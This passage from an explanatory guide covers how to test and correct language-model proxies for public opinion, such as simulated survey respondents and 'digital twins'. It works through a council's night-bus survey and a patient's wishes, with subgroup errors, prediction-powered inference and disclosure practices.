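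### Report errors by group, then repeat the test

A total can conceal where the errors fall. Suppose 30 of the 100 riders board at the hospital:

| Riders interviewed | Model says they object | They object | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stop (30) | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Other stops (70) | 81% | 51% | 30 points |
| All (100) | 84% | 60% | 24 points |

The model is tolerably accurate for hospital riders but badly wrong about the rest, who are almost evenly split. With only 30 interviews, though, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the council cares especially about hospital riders, it should interview about 60 of them and then give each one less weight in the total.

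Some groups are harder to predict because their members answer less consistently. For the fullest twins that Park and colleagues built, accuracy differed by 5.2 points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups, and people's own consistency differed by the same amount. The council should show each group's consistency beside the model's accuracy for that group. It should also compare groups on the same questions, because pooling unlike cases created the false impression that models favoured unions' claims.

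Next, the council should run the test again with the question reworded, the answer options reordered and a different version of the model. Park and colleagues warn that the commercial model behind their twins may change between versions, so a result from March may not hold in June. Each rerun needs some questions whose answers the council has kept private, because the earlier results may have leaked.

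A proxy can give consistent answers that are wrong. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), describes a study that repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both people and simulated respondents. The most careful simulation method reproduced its own results about as well as the human samples did, with consistency scores of 0.86 and 0.87. But average agreement with people's answers was below 0.50 in nearly all of the simulations.

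### A recognition test

Riders should also judge any written account of what losing the bus would mean, because models' judgments of summary quality agree only weakly with people's.

The council could collect 30 short accounts of what the change would mean for a rider. Riders write ten, planners and drivers write ten as they imagine a rider would, and the model writes ten. An editor corrects the spelling, cuts them all to a similar length and removes the labels. Other riders then read the accounts in random order and say whether they think a rider wrote each one and what sounds false in it.

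Suppose the readers attribute 70% of the real riders' accounts to riders, 40% of the outsiders' and 45% of the model's. The model then sounds more like an outsider than a rider. Without the outsiders' accounts, the council wouldn't know whether 45% was good or bad. It would also be a warning if the readers attributed 85% of the model's accounts to riders, a higher share than for the riders' own accounts.

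Researchers have tried parts of this test. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected accounts from all three sources but compared them mainly with software. In the study of Turing rewards, people tried to pick the real message from a pair, but they were guessing about a stranger rather than a group they belonged to. Hullman and colleagues describe several similar studies, in which researchers took raters' failure to spot the model's text as evidence that the simulation was valid. Neither of the first two studies had members of a group judge all three kinds of account side by side.

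Riders may approve of an inaccurate account. A rider knows their own reasons for objecting but not those of the other 999. The 60% who object may recognise themselves in an account that says riders are furious, even though it leaves out the 40% who don't object. Riders may also prefer a flattering account to a true one.

Readers who judge accounts one at a time also miss flattening. Ten accounts by a nurse who finishes at four in the morning could each sound real, but together they would suggest that every rider is a nurse. Software can pick up patterns that readers miss. In the Lithuanian study, a simple program distinguished almost perfectly between questionnaires completed by the models and those completed by people. The riders' comments on what sounds false or is missing are probably the most useful result of a recognition test, because the council can act on them.

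### Using interviews to correct the model

The council has interviewed 100 riders and has predictions for the other 900. It can use those predictions without assuming they are accurate, through a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for problems such as estimating deforestation from satellite images, where a program can label every image but people can check only a few.

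The idea is to measure the model's average error on the people whose answers are known, and subtract it from the model's estimate for everyone else:

corrected estimate = average prediction for the 900 − average of (prediction − answer) for the 100

The model predicts that 84% of the 900 object. It also predicted 84% for the 100, but 60% of them actually objected, so its predictions were too high by an average of 24 points. The corrected estimate for the 900 is 84 − 24 = 60%. If the model had predicted 80% for the 900, the corrected estimate would be 56%.

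The correction works however biased the model is, as long as the 100 people interviewed are a random sample of the same riders and nobody has used their answers to train or adjust the model. If the council had interviewed people only at the hospital stop, where the error is 10 points, it would have wrongly corrected 84% to 74%.

The correction removes the bias, but it can also make the estimate less certain. The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically lands from the truth because of who happened to be in the sample. For the corrected estimate it is

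standard error = √(variance of the model's errors ÷ 100 + variance of its predictions ÷ 900)

The model's error is +1 for the 32 riders whom it wrongly expected to object, −1 for the 8 whom it wrongly expected not to, and 0 for the other 60. The variance of these errors is 0.40 − 0.24² = 0.342. The variance of the predictions is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134. This gives

√(0.342 ÷ 100 + 0.134 ÷ 900) = 0.060

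or 6.0 points. For the interviews alone, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 points. (Both figures are slightly too high, because they ignore that the 100 are a tenth of all the riders.) So the council would have got a better estimate by ignoring the model. Its errors vary more from rider to rider than the riders' answers do, and the correction brings in that extra variation.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

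estimate = average answer of the 100 + λ × (average prediction for the 900 − average prediction for the 100)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best λ is the covariance between answers and predictions, divided by the variance of the predictions and by 1 + 100 ÷ 900. For the night bus, the covariance is 0.52 − 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.016, so the best λ is about 0.11. Using it lowers the standard error from 4.90 points to 4.88.

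How much the model can help depends on r, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of predictions, n interviews are worth

n ÷ (1 − r²)

interviews without a model. For 100 interviews, this gives:

| Correlation r | Interviews they are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.09 (the night bus) | 101 |
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |

The average correlation in the Columbia mega-study was 0.20, so even millions of simulated answers from twins like the ones it tested would typically add as much information as four more people for every 100 real people surveyed.

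### How much this has saved in practice

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes using the method routinely, with people as the gold standard and model answers as "potentially informative observations". Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. They also cite *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which used 100 human answers and reports gains of up to 14% on two large social surveys.

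Wang, Hunt and colleagues asked whether twins could make up the shortfall in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. That requires r² above 0.1, or a correlation (r) above about 0.32, but the highest in their 12 experiments was 0.26. They then tried a more favourable subject, how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.22.

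Larger gains are possible. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a related method and found one setting in which model predictions improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants. Kinzinger and Hartmann reached an average correlation of 0.59 with twins built from a long-running German survey, which would make 100 interviews about as precise as 153 without the twins. But their test questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompts, and a new question about a bus would probably be harder to predict.

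A council with several questions could save more by interviewing more people on the ones where the model helps least. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a model that may predict who would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte but not who wants to ban gas stoves. But nobody knows which questions a model is good at until some people have answered them.

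Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, that researchers who have enough human answers to measure a model's bias reliably may be just as happy using those answers alone. In the night bus case, the interviews alone would clearly serve as well, so the council should report their result of 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

### People who cannot be asked

Neither Ruth, since her stroke, nor the riders of 2045, as yet, can answer questions, so the best available tests of their proxies use other people or other times.

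A *backtest* makes a prediction using only what people knew at an earlier date, then compares it with what happened. A hospital could have a model predict the wishes of patients who can't speak from texts written before the illness, seal the predictions, and ask the patients who recover. But patients who recover may differ from those who don't, and surviving a serious illness can change what a person wants, so someone who says "I'm glad you operated" might have answered differently beforehand.

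For future riders, the council could give a model the documents the council had in 2006, ask what riders would want in 2026, and check the answer by surveying today's riders, some of whom were children in 2006 and had no say. Leakage is a serious obstacle, because a current model was trained on text about the 20 years since. Telling it to ignore that text isn't enough. The council would need a model trained only on text from before 2006, and one trained on so much less text might be a poor guide to what current models can do.

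The baseline should be the guess that riders in 2026 want what riders wanted in 2006. This baseline may be hard to beat over short periods, since *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* found that people's answers to repeated questions were stable from year to year. A model that beats it has still done so over only one stretch of history. The test also can't include people who would be riding in 2026 if the council had kept a route it cut in 2010.

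The other option is to test on similar people who can answer, such as healthy volunteers in their seventies. This would show whether the model can infer treatment wishes from people's messages at all. But a healthy person imagining a stroke may answer differently from someone who has had one.

Researchers also can't assume that a correction learned from one group will suit another. Wang, Hunt and colleagues measured models' errors on 1,056 Democrats and Republicans, then used those errors to correct predictions for 1,387 other people. For most models, the correction brought the estimates closer to the first group's results. For Llama 4 Scout, it moved the estimates slightly further away when the prompt gave only a person's party. The researchers point out that even a close match wouldn't have proved the estimates accurate for the second group, because nobody had asked those people the questions.

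Both kinds of test can show that a method fails on people who resemble Ruth, which is a good reason not to use it. Neither can show that a prediction about Ruth herself is right, so even if the method passes, her doctor should describe the answer as a prediction that nobody has been able to check, and say which people the tests involved.

### What to disclose, and how people can correct it

Anyone who reads a proxy's answer needs enough information to judge it, and so do the people it describes. For the night bus, the council could publish a note like this:

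> To help us understand what night bus riders think of the vans, we had a language model read 200 texts, 40 of them by riders. It estimated that 84% of riders object. We then interviewed 100 randomly chosen riders, and 60 objected, so we are using 60% (give or take 10 points) instead of the model's figure. The model was right about 60 of the 100 riders, no better than assuming that everyone objects. Its estimate was 10 points too high for riders at the hospital stop and 30 points too high for the others. We did not interview anyone under 18. We took the list of objections from riders' own words, and each objection links to its source.

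The council should also publish the model's name and version, the date, the prompt, any changes it made after seeing results, and the name of the official responsible. If it tried five models and reported the best, it should say so. If it can't publish a source without identifying someone, it can describe the source and let an independent person check it.

The council should post the note at the stops and on the bus, with a phone number, early enough for riders' corrections to affect the vote. An official who didn't build the proxy should answer each correction and record what changed.

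Riders can correct some claims on their own but not others. If the council misquotes a rider's email, that rider can have it corrected. A rider who says "most of us don't object" can't settle that alone, and neither can the model, but the complaint may be a reason to interview more people. If ten riders say the list of objections leaves out the danger of waiting alone for a van, the council should add it straight away, because it can take the point seriously without knowing what percentage of riders share it.

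The riders who send corrections will often be the same ones who wrote letters, so the council should also show the draft to some randomly chosen riders and pay them for their time.

Ruth's daughter and friends should be able to add to the passages a prediction is based on, for example if Ruth had since changed her mind about care homes. If Ruth recovers, the doctor should show her the record and let her correct it.
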